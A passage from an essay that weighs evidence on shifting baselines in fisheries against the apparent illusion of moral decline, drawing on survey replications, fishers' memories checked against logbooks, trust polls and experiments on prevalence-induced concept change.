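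This pattern is a reason to doubt the decline even without a record of how people behaved. If a man of 65 and a woman of 25 both say that the decline began around the time they were born, they disagree about the date by forty years. A real decline is unlikely to have started around the time each respondent was born. But the researchers had told respondents to give their best guess about times before they were alive, so the 25-year-old who gives 1960 and 1980 the same rating may not know whether people changed between them.

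Transparent Replications, part of the organisation Clearer Thinking, independently repeated this study with 533 participants and published its analysis plan before collecting the data (*Replication of a study from "The illusion of moral decline"*, 2024). The table shows how much the average rating changed over each period.

| Period | Original study | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| 40 to 20 years before birth | +0.09 | +0.09 |
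| 20 years before birth to birth | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Birth to age 20 | −0.18 | −0.31 |
| Age 20 to the present | −0.68 | −0.73 |

In both studies, only the two declines after birth were statistically significant. The replication confirms that Americans reliably give these answers, but it did not examine whether the answers are true, as *Are people less moral than they used to be?* (Handley-Miner and Travis M., 2024) acknowledges.

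Anderson (2025), in *Replication of "The Illusion of Moral Decline" by Mastroianni & Gilbert*, repeated the earlier survey that asked only about the present, the year respondents turned 20 and the year they were born. The smaller sample of 86 participants perceived a moral decline of 1.08 points since birth and 0.81 points since age 20. The perceived decline of 0.28 points between birth and age 20 was not statistically significant in such a small sample.

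The replications leave some doubt about the effect of age. Mastroianni and Gilbert's study of the years before and after birth again found that young and old people perceived the same decline per year. If that is right, a 65-year-old should report much more total decline than a 25-year-old, but Transparent Replications found no detectable effect of age on the total. Its participants reported a fall of about 1 point since birth, and their average age was in the forties, so a constant rate would add about 0.02 points for each year of age. The replication's estimate was 0.003, with a margin of error of about 0.01 either way. This isn't a perfect test, because the model also adjusted for other characteristics, such as parenthood, but it suggests that the young may see a faster decline than the old.

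That would be consistent with BEAM. In the example above, the woman's impression improves by 2.2 points over the first ten years she looks back and by only 0.9 over the next ten. Someone who looks back sixty years should therefore report a slower average decline than someone who looks back twenty.

BEAM explains why people see no change across the years before they were born, but not, by itself, why they rate those years so highly. In the example, a year with no memories would have an impression of zero, which is worse than her impression of twenty years ago. But respondents thought that people before their birth were as good as people had ever been, and they gave one of the highest ratings to the year of their birth, which they can't remember either. They may take their earliest impressions as a baseline and assume that things had always been like that.

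Mastroianni and Gilbert call BEAM a viable candidate, but they say that the illusion surely has several causes and accept that their studies do not show which of them produced it. A more direct test would change what people are exposed to, for example by giving some people mostly good news about strangers for several months. Researchers could also check whether people whose bad memories fade fastest see the most decline.

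### Mistaking a change in oneself for a change in the world

Even when their memories haven't faded, people may see decline because they mistake changes in themselves for changes in the world. Richard Eibach, Lisa Libby and Thomas Gilovich proposed this explanation in 2003. Eibach, Libby and Ehrlinger (2012), in *Unrecognized Changes in the Self Contribute to Exaggerated Judgments of External Decline*, applied it to beliefs about social decline and studied common personal changes such as becoming a parent. A new father, for example, may start to notice speeding cars and swearing on television. If he doesn't realise that he has become more alert to them, he may conclude that they have become more common.

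On this account, the father may remember correctly that he saw few speeding cars in his twenties, but he saw few because he wasn't looking for them. The account also explains why people see no decline in the years before they were born, when they had no earlier self to compare with. We therefore can't use the study of those years to decide between this explanation and BEAM.

The study of personal acquaintances is more helpful. People who have become more alert to bad behaviour should notice it in old friends too, yet respondents thought their acquaintances had improved. This is evidence for BEAM, though weaker if respondents had already lost touch with the friends who behaved badly.

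If becoming a parent makes the world seem worse, parents might also report more moral decline than other people. The evidence is inconsistent. Mastroianni and Gilbert found no detectable difference in most of their surveys, but in the study of personal acquaintances, people without children saw more decline. Transparent Replications state that parents saw more decline, but the coefficient in their table has the same sign as the one from the acquaintance study, so the two results might agree, depending on how the replication coded parenthood. Comparing parents with non-parents is a weak test anyway. It would be better for researchers to survey the same people before and after they had a child, and to ask about dangers as well as kindness.

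People may also think worse of others as they learn more about them. In *Perceived changes in trait attributions to others and the self* (2022), Sanbonmatsu, Adams and White asked people how their impressions had changed on 133 traits. Participants said their impressions of others had become more negative over time, while their impressions of themselves had become more positive. The researchers suggest this is partly because good impressions change more easily than bad ones. Most people behave honestly most of the time, so we tend to assume a new colleague is honest. One theft is enough to change our minds, but one honest act would do little for the reputation of a known thief.

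Someone who had learned about other people in this way could easily mistake what they had learned for a decline in people's behaviour. But the finding is hard to reconcile with Mastroianni and Gilbert's respondents saying that people they had known for fifteen years had improved. Perhaps people end most friendships that disappoint them and no longer count those friends as part of their personal world.

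In Experimental History, Mastroianni finds several other explanations incomplete. Growing up might feel like moral decline because adults are nicer to children than to each other, but this can't explain why people also see a decline since they were 20. Old television programmes might give people a rosy idea of the past, but people see decline over recent years too. Idealised memories of their own youth might explain why people complain about young people, but not why they believe the same individuals have got worse.

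The argument from recent years depends on how short a period people can judge. Mastroianni cites a decline that people saw between 2016 and 2020, but Mastroianni and Gilbert report that this result is no longer significant when they include the participants they had excluded. Their results for longer periods, such as 2010 to 2020, do not have this problem. Politics doesn't explain the belief either, because liberals also saw decline, though less than conservatives did in most of the surveys.

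### Where people saw progress

People did think that some things had improved. In the old American polls, 59% of respondents said that the treatment of African Americans had improved, 51% said this about people with physical disabilities, and 50% said it about gay people. Mastroianni and Gilbert take these exceptions as evidence that respondents were reporting considered beliefs and not just a vague despair about humanity. They also point out that people reported more decline over longer periods, as they should if they believed that it was continuous.

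BEAM does not easily explain the exceptions, however. News about the treatment of minorities includes plenty of discrimination and violence, so we might expect the mechanism to produce an illusion of decline here too. Perhaps it didn't because people know some of the history. An American who has learned about segregation at school doesn't need to rely on faded memories of the news to decide whether the treatment of black people has improved. She has no comparable history of how often strangers helped each other in 1960, so she may fall back on her general impression of the past.

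If this is right, teaching people the record should make them less likely to see a decline that did not happen. It probably would not convince everyone, since about half of the poll respondents did not say that the treatment of gay people had improved.

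## How each bias can explain away the evidence for the other

Anyone who believes in either bias can use it to dismiss the evidence for the other. Much of the evidence for shifting baselines comes from asking older people about the past, while the evidence that moral decline is an illusion comes largely from asking people about the present and comparing their answers with those in old polls.

The case for a shifting baseline often goes like this:

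1. Older people describe a richer past than younger people do.
2. Older people remember the past correctly.
3. So the past really was richer, and younger people don't know it.

A sceptic who thinks people are prone to declinism will deny that older people's accounts of a richer past show a real decline. If people remember more fish than there were, older people will describe a richer past even where fish numbers have not changed.

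The case for an illusion of moral decline has a similar form:

1. People in different decades gave similar ratings to the morality of those around them.
2. They judged by the same standard.
3. So morality has not declined, and people who say it has are wrong.

Here too the sceptic will deny the second step, on the grounds that standards have moved.

Both objections are easy to make, but how much they matter depends on the size of the error. If an old fisher says catches have fallen by 90% but overstates past catches by 10%, the real fall is still 89%.

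### Fishers' memories and their logbooks

Thurstan, Buckley and colleagues (2015), in *Setting the Record Straight*, checked fishers' memories of their catches against written records. They interviewed about 250 people who fished along the east coast of Queensland, Australia, and asked them to recall a good, a typical and a poor day's catch at different points in their careers. They waited until the end of each interview to ask whether the fisher had kept records, so nobody could look up the answers. They could compare the memories of 74 fishers, most of them commercial, with logbook entries from the same periods, the oldest from 1964.

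On average, a catch that a fisher remembered as good was larger than 89% of the logbook catches from that period, and one remembered as poor was larger than 18%. These figures didn't change detectably with time, so fishers described a good day from decades ago about as well as a recent one.

They were less accurate about typical catches. They put their typical catch for the past year 10.8% above the logbook average, though the margin of error included zero. The overstatement grew by 0.65 percentage points for each year further back they were recalling. At that rate, someone looking back fifty years would overstate the typical catch by about 43%.

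This bias could create a false decline. If catches had stayed the same for fifty years, such a fisher would report that they had fallen by 23%. If they had really halved, he would report a fall of 61%. So a reported fall of 20% might be entirely due to faulty memory, but one of 80% would still mean a real fall of about 74%.

The bias probably arises because catches are very uneven. Suppose a fisher lands 10 kilograms on nine days out of ten and 110 kilograms on the tenth. His median catch is 10 kilograms, but his mean catch is 20. In Queensland, what fishers called typical was closer to the mean than to the median. Thurstan and colleagues suggest that big catches stand out in memory and raise people's idea of an ordinary day, and that this effect grows with time. Fishers may also leave out days when they caught nothing. In the 16 logbooks that recorded such days, including them increased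 the overstatement by a further 12%.

The fishers in this study may have remembered better than most people would in an ordinary survey, because the interviewers first took each of them through their career, using events such as a change of boat or new rules to jog their memory. Even so, the catches they described as "poor" ranged from the worst in a fisher's logbook to better than half of that fisher's catches. Thurstan and colleagues think it would help to define such words beforehand, for instance by telling fishers that a good catch means one in the top 10%.

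The paper concludes that its results support the existence of shifting baseline syndrome. This is puzzling, because overstating past catches makes a decline look larger, whereas shifting baselines make it look smaller. The results seem to be better evidence of memory illusion, though even that depends on whether a fisher's catches had risen or fallen. If they had risen over his career because he bought better equipment, overstating the early ones would make his past look more like his present, as personal amnesia does.

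### An extinction risk that depends on memory

In the central Philippines, the apparent extinction risk of a seahorse species depended on how far researchers trusted fishers' memories. O'Donnell, Pajaro and Vincent (2010), in *How does the accuracy of fisher knowledge affect seahorse conservation status?*, studied a small seahorse fishery that lacked long-term data. They combined fishers' memories of earlier catch rates with logbooks from more recent years. The fishers described a historic decline, but the logbooks showed no such trend.

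O'Donnell and colleagues then calculated the decline in seahorses under different assumptions about how much the fishers exaggerated. When they assumed no exaggeration, they got the steepest decline and the most worrying risk category. When they allowed for faulty memories, the decline was smaller, though only the assumption had changed.

If the fishery had already depleted the seahorses before the logbooks began, the logbooks would show a stable population at a low level. A scientist who ignored the interviews and relied on the logbooks would then treat the depleted population as the baseline, which is the mistake Pauly described. O'Donnell and colleagues warn that using data only from recent decades could lead scientists to underestimate the risk of extinction.

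In a commentary on the study, *Shifting baselines and memory illusions*, Daw (2010) points out that the longest-serving fisher perceived the greatest decline. This fisher might have remembered an abundance that the others never saw, in which case the others had generational amnesia. But a few extraordinary catches might also have distorted the fisher's memory of the early years, and there were no logbooks from those years to check it against.

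Daw lists other ways people could misjudge a decline when they rely on catches. The table below groups them for the case where the fish population is falling and people are fishing more.

| What the bias affects | Makes the decline look smaller | Makes the decline look larger |
|---|---|---|
| How much a fisher catches for a given effort | Better equipment or skill; travelling to new fishing grounds | Worse equipment, ill health or ageing; crowding by other fishers; losing the easiest fish first |
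| What scientists know | Records that start too late | None listed |
| What fishers perceive | Personal amnesia; generational amnesia; catches that vary a lot | Memory illusion |

Fishers may also switch between species, which could bias the result in either direction.

Even a perfect memory of catches isn't enough to show that fish have declined. A man of 70 may correctly remember catching twice as much at 35, but the main reason might be that he was younger. His neighbour might have caught the same amount every year while the fish declined, because she kept buying better equipment. To use their memories as evidence about fish, a researcher also has to know how their fishing changed. Daw lists more biases that hide a decline than biases that exaggerate one, but some of them may be tiny, so the count doesn't show which way the overall error usually goes.

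A later study of the seahorse fishery checked the interviews more directly. In *Comparing fisher interviews, logbooks, and catch landings estimates of extraction rates*, O'Donnell, Molloy and Vincent (2012) compared interviews, logbooks and observations of the catch as fishers brought it ashore from 1996 to 2007. None showed any trend. However, fishers remembered a typical catch as far larger than the observers and logbooks recorded, while their memories of a bad catch were about right. An individual fisher's account of a given year was also unrelated to what observers had seen him land.

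O'Donnell drew on this research in a 2011 thesis, *Uniting historic perspectives, human behaviour, and habitat use to assess the future*, and concluded that interviews are a reasonable guide to trends but not to the actual size of catches. This makes sense because a constant exaggeration cancels out when someone compares two periods. A fisher who always reports double his real catch will still be right about whether it has changed. A false decline appears only if he exaggerates older catches more than recent ones.

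But those eleven years were an easy test of memory. If the seahorse fishers' exaggeration had grown at the rate measured in Queensland, it would have increased by only about 7% of the true catch over the whole period, which a survey could easily miss. The same rate would matter much more for someone looking back over a working life.

### Ten years in Golfo Dulce

Errors of memory can also hide a decline. For *The value and limitations of local ecological knowledge* (2021), Bessesen and González-Suárez interviewed fishers and tour guides in Golfo Dulce, a gulf on Costa Rica's Pacific coast. They asked 82 people in 2010 and 23 in 2020 how often they saw whales, dolphins, sea turtles, whale sharks and sea snakes, on a scale from "never" to "always". Thirteen people took part both times, and in 2020 the researchers also asked them whether each kind of animal had become more or less common over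 the decade.

The researchers could therefore compare the change the thirteen remembered with the change in their own answers. As an independent check, the researchers had also spent 30 days on the water in each period, recording every animal they saw.

People described the present fairly well. Boat crews saw sea snakes 37 times in 2010 and 57 times in 2020, and the thirteen also reported seeing them more often. But what they said about changes in animal numbers had no detectable relation to changes in how often they reported seeing the animals. None of them reported seeing turtles more often in 2020 than in 2010, yet several said turtles had increased. Most said whales had increased, although they reported seeing them as often as before or less often.

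Thirteen people are too few to establish a general rule, and some of the apparent contradictions may not be real. A guide who saw whales "occasionally" in both years could still be right that their numbers had grown, if "occasionally" covered both numbers. The boat crews encountered whales too rarely to check this, twice in 2010 and three times in 2020. They saw turtles far more often, 80 times in the earlier period and 69 in the later one, so the people who thought turtles had increased were probably wrong.

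Overall, the errors made the present look better. People who said an animal had increased often credited conservation, such as the removal of commercial fishing vessels from the gulf. Bessesen and González-Suárez suggest that someone who believes a policy is working may conclude that wildlife must be recovering. This resembles the "policy placebo effect" that Lovell and colleagues described.

This weakens the argument that declinism explains older people's reports of decline. Showing that people misremember change doesn't show that they exaggerate decline, because they could misremember it in either direction. If the retired angler thinks the new rules have saved his river, he may report less decline than there was.

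The findings also seem to contradict O'Donnell's, since the people in Golfo Dulce were better at judging levels than trends. But they only had to choose from five broad answers, which is easier than estimating a number of seahorses. They also had to detect real changes, whereas the Philippine fishers only had to notice that catches had stayed the same.

### Two worlds that look alike

Imagine the same bay in two worlds. In world A, the number of fish falls by 1% a year and everyone remembers past numbers perfectly. In world B, the number of fish never changes, but people's memories inflate past numbers by 0.65% for every year that has passed, as memories of typical catches did in Queensland. A researcher asks a younger person to compare the present with 20 years ago, and an older person to compare it with 60 years ago. The table shows how large a fall each reports. The last column is for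 a third world, where the fish decline as in A and memories inflate as in B.

| Looking back | World A: real decline | World B: inflated memory | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 18% | 12% | 28% |
| 60 years | 45% | 28% | 61% |

The older person reports the larger decline in all three scenarios, so a vote count such as Soga and Gaston's would treat each one as support for shifting baselines.

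The size of the reported declines doesn't help much either. If the fish really declined by 0.55% a year and people remembered perfectly, they would report declines of 10% and 28%, which no ordinary survey could distinguish from the 12% and 28% in world B.

One reliable fish count from early in the period would be enough to tell world A from world B. Sixty years ago, the bay in world A held 83% more fish than it does today, while the bay in world B held the same number as today.

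Even without fish counts, researchers could test whether memories inflate over time by asking the same person about the same year twice. Suppose a woman describes the bay as it was in 2000, first in 2020 and again in 2040. In world A, she gives the same number both times. In world B, her number rises from 13% above the truth to 26% above it. Thurstan and colleagues interviewed 20 fishers a second time and found no inconsistencies, but they did all their interviews within about two years, too short a time for much inflation to build up.

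Asking fishers different questions might also help. In Queensland, time inflated memories of typical catches but had no detectable effect on memories of good and poor ones. If fishers say their typical catch has fallen while their good and poor catches have stayed the same, we should suspect world B, because in world A all three should have fallen. Daw also suggests asking when a fisher last caught or saw a species, which doesn't require estimating a quantity.

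Researchers could also ask about something they know has not declined. People in world B would report a decline in that too. The bird studies in England partly did this by including species that had become more common, such as the wood pigeon.

The last way to tell the two worlds apart is to compare what people said about the present at different dates. If pollsters had asked people every year how many fish were in the bay, the answers would have fallen by 45% over sixty years in world A and stayed level in world B. Mastroianni and Gilbert applied this test to morality. The test works for fish as long as people can count them, but for morality it also requires that people in different years mean the same thing by their answers.

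### Whether level ratings mean that nothing changed

A Los Angeles driver who called the traffic "heavy" in 1990 and calls it "heavy" today could still say, correctly, that it has got worse. Her ratings would be level, but she would report a decline. Mastroianni and Gilbert found the same pattern for morality. It could mean that people imagine a decline, or that they rate each period by the standards of its time and can still compare the two periods.

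Most of Mastroianni and Gilbert's questions are about specific acts, which mostly avoids the problem of words changing meaning. But people's circumstances can change even when a question's meaning doesn't. Someone who now does most of her shopping online has fewer chances to let a stranger go ahead of her in a queue. If she still lets strangers go ahead as often as she did ten years ago, she may have become more considerate. Similarly, a man may avoid being mugged because he no longer goes out at night.

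Mastroianni and Gilbert also point to historical records showing that murder, slavery and conquest have become less common over the centuries. Murder counts don't depend on what people mean by "kind", but they are weak evidence about everyday behaviour.

Pollsters could measure a moving standard directly by describing the same behaviour to people every few years and asking them to rate it. For example, they could describe a man who finds a wallet, keeps the cash and posts the rest back to its owner. If people in 2020 rated him "fairly honest" and people in 2040 rated him "very honest", the standard would have fallen. They could then correct the general ratings for the change. It's too late for 1970, but a series that began now would make it easier to judge complaints about moral decline in 2050.

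### Safety, tolerance and the choice of years

In *Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline?*, the blogger Scott Alexander raises several further doubts about the polls. One is that most of the series about current morality cover only about 2000 to 2015, while people who miss the good old days rarely mean the year 2000. One series goes back to the 1960s and three to the 1970s.

Mastroianni and Gilbert's respondents thought that people had become less kind and honest between 2000 and 2020, and the polls are a fair test of that belief. But they provide little evidence against the claim that people were kinder in 1955.

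In the series from the 1960s, respondents say whether there is anywhere within a mile of home where they would be afraid to walk alone at night. According to Alexander, 34% said yes in the 1960s and 37% say yes today, although the rate of violent crime is now about 2.5 times as high. He suggests that the answers stayed nearly level because many people who felt unsafe in city centres moved to the suburbs, where they felt safe again.

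This is a good example of poll results staying level during a large change. It's less useful as evidence that Mastroianni and Gilbert are wrong about morality. As Alexander says himself, violent crime is a poor measure of how moral people are, since longer prison sentences can reduce it without making anyone kinder. He also notes that violent crime is lower now than in 1990, so over most of the years the polls cover, crime doesn't support the idea that people were getting worse.

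Alexander thinks that people may judge the present by the standards of their youth. He also objects to the choice of topics, because he found no questions about sex, religion, hard work or respect for elders, which many people would include in morality. He accepts that this objection matters less if the claim is only about kindness and honesty.

Alexander also thinks the polls may be too insensitive to detect change. In some of them, pollsters asked in 2002 and again in 2013 whether the treatment of gay people had got better or worse. Only about half of respondents saw an improvement, which puzzles him. If people miss such a large improvement, they might also miss a large decline.

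Another problem with using such questions as evidence of stability is that they are about change rather than present conditions. If half of respondents said in 2002 that things had got better, and half said so again in 2013, the natural reading would be that things had kept improving.

### The fall in trust

Alexander's most serious evidence is about trust, where ratings did fall. Since 1972, the General Social Survey has asked American adults whether most people can be trusted or you can't be too careful. Alexander reproduces a graph in which the share who chose the trusting answer falls from about 45% to about 30% over fifty years. Yet the year of the survey explains only 0.8% of the variation in people's answers, and Mastroianni and Gilbert treat effects of this size as negligible.

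The two figures are consistent because answers vary so much within any one year. If the trusting share falls steadily from 45% to 30%, and the surveys are evenly spread, the date will explain almost exactly 0.8% of the variation. The statistic also doesn't show whether answers to a question rose or fell.

Mastroianni and Gilbert also used a test in which an effect smaller than 0.1 standard deviations counts as negligible. Trust fell by about 0.3 standard deviations in total. If they classed that fall as negligible, as Alexander says, they can't have applied the limit to the total change, but they may have applied it to the change per year. That would make the test much too lenient, because a fall of just under 0.1 standard deviations every year would count as negligible even though it would add up to nearly two standard deviations in twenty years.

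The long fall in trust is well established, but the current level is less certain. *Americans' Trust in One Another*, a Pew Research Center report (Silver, Keeter and colleagues, 2025), gives the General Social Survey's figures as 46% in 1972 and 34% in 2018. Pew's own poll in 2023–24 also found 34%. But *The Long Retreat of Trust*, an unsigned essay using later General Social Survey data, gives 26% for 2022 and 25% for 2024, the lowest figures in the series.

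Part of this gap may exist because the General Social Survey moved towards web interviews around the time of the pandemic, and people may answer differently on a screen than to an interviewer. *The Long Retreat of Trust* warns that this could account for some of the latest drop. Pew asked more than 4,000 people the question in both 2020 and 2025, and found that 14% had become trusting while 11% had stopped trusting. Between a quarter and a third of Americans now say that most people can be trusted, down from nearly half in 1972, but it's unclear whether trust has kept falling since 2018.

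On this question, then, people's ratings of each other have fallen over the decades. This doesn't show that people have become less trustworthy, because trust is also an opinion. If the news makes strangers look worse than they are, people may trust them less even though they behave as well as ever. The experiments in which Americans cooperated more often with strangers in 2017 than in 1956 give some support to this explanation. If both records are right, Americans became more cooperative, at least in laboratories, while trusting each other less.

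Silver and colleagues report that each recent generation has been less trusting than the one before, and that average trust fell as the older generations died. Among Americans, 44% of those aged 65 and over say that most people can be trusted, compared with 26% of those under 30. Much of the decline in trust therefore doesn't come from people who watched others get worse and changed their minds.

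Younger people may rate others as less trustworthy because they grew up among less trustworthy people or heard more bad news. They may also have a higher standard for calling someone trustworthy, in which case ratings would fall even if behaviour stayed the same. In the traffic example, the standard falls instead, which keeps ratings level while conditions get worse. A critic who says that standards have moved therefore has to say whether they rose or fell.

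Polls in countries where trust has risen could help show whether people complain of moral decline even when trust is not falling. Silver and colleagues cite surveys in which trust rose by around ten percentage points or more over two decades in Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, Singapore and the UK. Mastroianni and Gilbert's foreign polls on moral decline end in 2007, too early to show what people in these countries thought as trust rose. If most Canadians still said in new polls that people are getting worse, they would be reporting a decline even though their own trust in other people had risen.

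## Whether one mechanism can produce both errors

So far the two biases have been rival explanations for the same complaint, but they might have a common cause. Perhaps people form their idea of what is normal early in life and keep it. They would then see any later loss as a decline, and their standard would be lost when they died. An old man would complain that the fish have gone, and his granddaughter would never miss them, because each compares the present with their own youth.

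### A loss passed down three generations

Take a bay whose fish stock falls by 1% a year for ninety years, while three generations fish it for thirty years each.

| Generation | Stock when it starts | Stock when it stops | Fall it sees | Fall since the first generation started |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 74 | 26% | 26% |
| Second | 74 | 55 | 26% | 45% |
| Third | 55 | 40 | 26% | 60% |

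Each generation of fishermen correctly says that fishing has got worse, but dates the decline to the start of its own career, so nobody reports the full 60% decline. A historian who read their accounts in order would find the same complaint every thirty years, and might wrongly conclude that old fishermen always complain, whether or not fishing has got worse.

This removes much of the apparent conflict between the two biases, since a community can lose track of a long decline while all its members complain about the part they saw. The complaints might get milder as the loss adds up. The first generation sees the stock fall by 26 units and the third by only 14, so people who notice amounts more than percentages would find the later fall less alarming.

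Poll ratings of the same bay could also stay level for ninety years while most of the fish disappear. If each generation rates the bay out of ten as it retires, and gives a ten to the bay of its youth, every generation will answer 7.4. A shifting standard is less likely to explain the level ratings of morality that Mastroianni and Gilbert found, because most of their questions were about specific acts. If people were asked how many fish they caught last week, their answers would show the decline in the bay, whatever their standard.

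However, the early-life baseline alone can't make people see a decline in a single good that hasn't declined. If the stock stays at 100 for ninety years, every generation compares 100 with 100 and sees no change. To see a decline that isn't there, people would also have to misremember the past, misjudge the present, or care about more than one good.

### Two values moving in opposite directions

In *Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline?*, Scott Alexander suggests that each generation absorbs the moral standards of its childhood and judges later years by them. Someone born in 1940 might have learned that being good meant going to church, working hard and staying chaste until marriage. By 2020, according to Alexander's figures, church membership had fallen from 75% to 50%, premarital sex had risen from 20% to 75%, and the share of prime-age men outside the labour force had risen from 3% to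 12%. People in 2020 do badly by the standards of 1940 partly because they no longer try to meet them.

Suppose a society scores 80 out of 100 for hard work and 50 for compassion, and fifty years later the scores are reversed. Whether this is a decline depends on how much weight a person gives each trait.

| | At the start | Fifty years later |
|---|---|---|
| Hard work | 80 | 50 |
| Compassion | 50 | 80 |
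| Overall, with hard work weighted 0.8 | 74 | 56 |
| Overall, with equal weights | 65 | 65 |
| Overall, with compassion weighted 0.8 | 56 | 74 |

A woman who grew up at the start and mostly values hard work sees a steep decline. Her grandson, who grew up fifty years later and mostly values compassion, thinks people used to be worse. If compassion then gives way to a third virtue, he too will see a decline in his old age. As long as values keep changing, every generation can see a decline within its own lifetime, even if the equally weighted total never falls.

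Alexander suggests that growing wealth might cause this change in values, because rich societies need hard work and chastity less and can more easily be compassionate. He also allows that a society may improve by its old standards. For example, people in 1940 might have condemned adultery but committed it anyway, and a later generation might have behaved better. On his account, people see a decline only if the change in values outweighs any such improvement.

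This account works only if children come to value most what the people around them are good at. If the woman had grown up among hard workers but learned to care mainly about compassion, she would have seen progress. Children probably learn some values this way, since parents tend to praise what they practise. But parents also preach virtues they lack, and some children reject their parents' values.

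It's also unclear that anyone in this story has made an error. The woman is right that people work less, and her conclusion follows from her priorities. Alexander makes this point about Livy, whose Roman ancestors had a law that let a husband kill his wife if he caught her drinking. Alexander suggests that Livy was partly complaining that Romans were no longer willing to be so harsh. If so, Livy was right about his contemporaries, and we can only object that his standards were terrible.

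Mastroianni and Gilbert excluded poll questions on topics whose moral importance had changed over time, such as men holding doors open for women, or differed between groups, such as going to church. Their polls therefore can't test Alexander's account of those topics. Their own surveys asked how kind, honest, nice and good people were, and of these words only "good" could easily include churchgoing. If people mean kindness, honesty and niceness when they complain of moral decline, changing values explain much less of the complaint.

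### When people think the decline began

On Alexander's account, people judge every year by the standards of their youth, so the years before they were born should also look bad to them, because people then lived by different standards. The grandson, for example, sees a rise from 56 to 74 over the fifty years before he grew up. Ratings should climb until about the time of a person's youth and fall afterwards.

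Alexander thinks the survey about the years before and after birth supports him. Respondents rated people from forty years before their own birth slightly lower than people from twenty years before it, which he says fits imprinting better than rose-tinted memory. The difference was tiny and could easily have arisen by chance, though the replication found it too. Imprinting also predicts that ratings should keep rising over the next twenty years, up to the respondent's birth, but neither study found any further rise.

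Alexander could reply that people know too little about the distant past to rate it lower. He could also say that children learn their standards from parents who grew up decades earlier, so the best years might come well before a person's birth. Both replies are reasonable, but they make the theory compatible with a peak almost anywhere between the parents' childhood and the respondent's own, so the survey provides little evidence for the theory.

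The flat ratings of morality before respondents were born fit BEAM, but they would also fit a real, continuous decline like the one in the bay. If the third generation of fishers were asked about the years before they started, they might well say that the stock had always been about 55. They would then date the decline to the start of their careers, just as survey respondents date moral decline to around their birth. So we can't tell from the survey whether people imagine a decline or see the latest part of a real one.

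Another of Mastroianni and Gilbert's results fits Alexander's account better than BEAM. Although respondents thought that their long-standing acquaintances had improved, they rated the younger people who had entered their personal world since 2005 as 0.23 points less moral than the older people who had left it. We would expect this if friends of the same age share standards that younger people do not. Under BEAM, we would expect little or no decline among people the respondents mostly knew good things about. But respondents may simply think that people become kinder with age, in which case they would rate the young lower in any period.

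A better test would use immigrants to separate the age at which people form their standards from the time at which their memories of a country begin. For example, researchers could ask a woman who moved from Brazil to Canada at 30, and has lived there for thirty years, how moral Canadians were at different dates.

| Explanation | Canadians before she arrived | Canadians since she arrived |
|---|---|---|
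| Standards formed in youth, with changing values | Changing, with no turning point when she arrived | Continues the earlier trend |
| BEAM | Level | Falling |
| Real decline, with no knowledge of earlier years | Level | Falling |

If immigrants see a decline that begins when they arrive, their childhood standards can't be the whole explanation. This test would not distinguish BEAM (biased exposure and memory) from a real decline, because that requires an independent record. Laboratory games provide such a record for cooperation with strangers, and they show that cooperation has risen.

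There is already some evidence of this kind about the environment. Gao and colleagues found that people's knowledge of the river and new town in Harbin depended on how long they had known the area, regardless of their age. This suggests that people form their baseline for a place when they get to know it, at whatever age that happens. Their baseline for river fish, then, may depend on when they arrived in the area rather than on what they absorbed in childhood.

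### Categories that grow as their members become rarer

Another possible common cause is relative judgment, in which people judge each thing they see against others they have seen recently, with no lasting baseline. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) tested this in seven experiments in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*. Gilbert later studied moral decline with Mastroianni.

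In the first experiment, 21 students looked at 1,000 dots, one at a time, and said whether each was blue. The dots ranged from very purple to very blue. At first, half came from the blue end of the range. For some students, that share then fell in steps to 6%, and they began to call dots blue that they had earlier said were not. The other students, for whom the share stayed at half, did not change their answers.

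The effect persisted when Levari and colleagues told students that blue dots would become rarer, and when they made the change suddenly. It also persisted when they asked students to be consistent and offered $10 to the five most consistent, though the payment seems to have reduced it somewhat. More complicated judgments shifted in the same way. As threatening faces became rarer, students judged more neutral faces to be threatening, and as unethical research proposals became rarer, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

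If this happens outside the laboratory, it could make people underestimate a decline when something good becomes rare, and an improvement when something bad becomes rare. A skipper who once called a day good if he landed 100 kilograms may start to count 60 kilograms as good once 100-kilogram days are rare. He would then keep reporting plenty of good days and miss much of the decline. A teacher whose pupils now seldom insult each other may start to count sarcasm as an insult and miss much of the improvement.

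The other way to miss a decline is for bad things to become so common that people stop counting the milder ones. Levari and colleagues tested this only with dots, raising the share of blue dots from 6% to 50% for some of 22 students. These students became less likely to call a borderline dot blue. The shift looked smaller than in the first experiment, although with so few people the difference could be due to chance. We don't know whether people would also narrow what they call "threatening" or "unethical" if threats and unethical proposals became more common.

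Levari and colleagues suggest that widening categories may be one reason most people think the world is getting worse despite great progress. But on its own, the effect mainly makes people underestimate progress. Suppose the teacher hears 40 insults and 20 sarcastic remarks a week and counts only the insults. Years later she hears 10 insults and 20 sarcastic remarks a week, and now counts both. Her total has fallen from 40 to 30, so she still sees an improvement but underestimates it. She would see a decline in manners only if there were many borderline remarks. With 40 sarcastic remarks a week in both years, her total would rise from 40 to 50.

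The effect also requires the world to change. Students who kept seeing the same share of blue dots showed no shift. If everyday morality has stayed level, as Mastroianni and Gilbert argue, widening categories can't explain why people think it has declined. They are a more plausible explanation where behaviour has improved, as it has in the cooperation games.

### Why rarity sometimes has the opposite effect

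Decades of earlier research had found that people are more likely to miss things that are rare. In one simulated baggage check, screeners missed a far larger share of weapons when 2% of bags contained one than when half did. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) suspected that the effect of rarity depended on whether people learned if their answers were right.

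Lyu and colleagues showed blue and purple dots to people online and cut the share of blue ones from 50% to 10%. Each person did the task once with feedback after every answer and once without. Without feedback, people called more of the borderline dots blue as blue became rarer, as in the 2018 experiments. With feedback, they called fewer of them blue. Lyu and colleagues explain that people without feedback notice only that they keep answering "not blue", and may start to answer "blue" more often to compensate. Feedback shows people that most of their mistakes are now purple dots they called blue, so they become more cautious about answering "blue".

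In a second experiment, which used rounded and bumpy shapes instead of dots, people widened the category only if they had done the task without feedback first. Those who had already done it with feedback stayed cautious. Being corrected may therefore keep people from widening a category later, when nobody is correcting them, though both parts of this experiment took place in a single session.

The widening effect also seems to be the less reliable of the two. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025), novices and medical professionals looked at pictures of white blood cells and picked out the abnormal ones. When the share of abnormal cells fell from 50% to 20%, both groups became more reluctant to call a cell abnormal if they received feedback, but changed little or not at all without it. After reviewing earlier studies,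 Lyu and colleagues conclude that categories reliably widen only when people get no feedback, don't know how common the thing they're looking for is, and have no clear standard for what counts.

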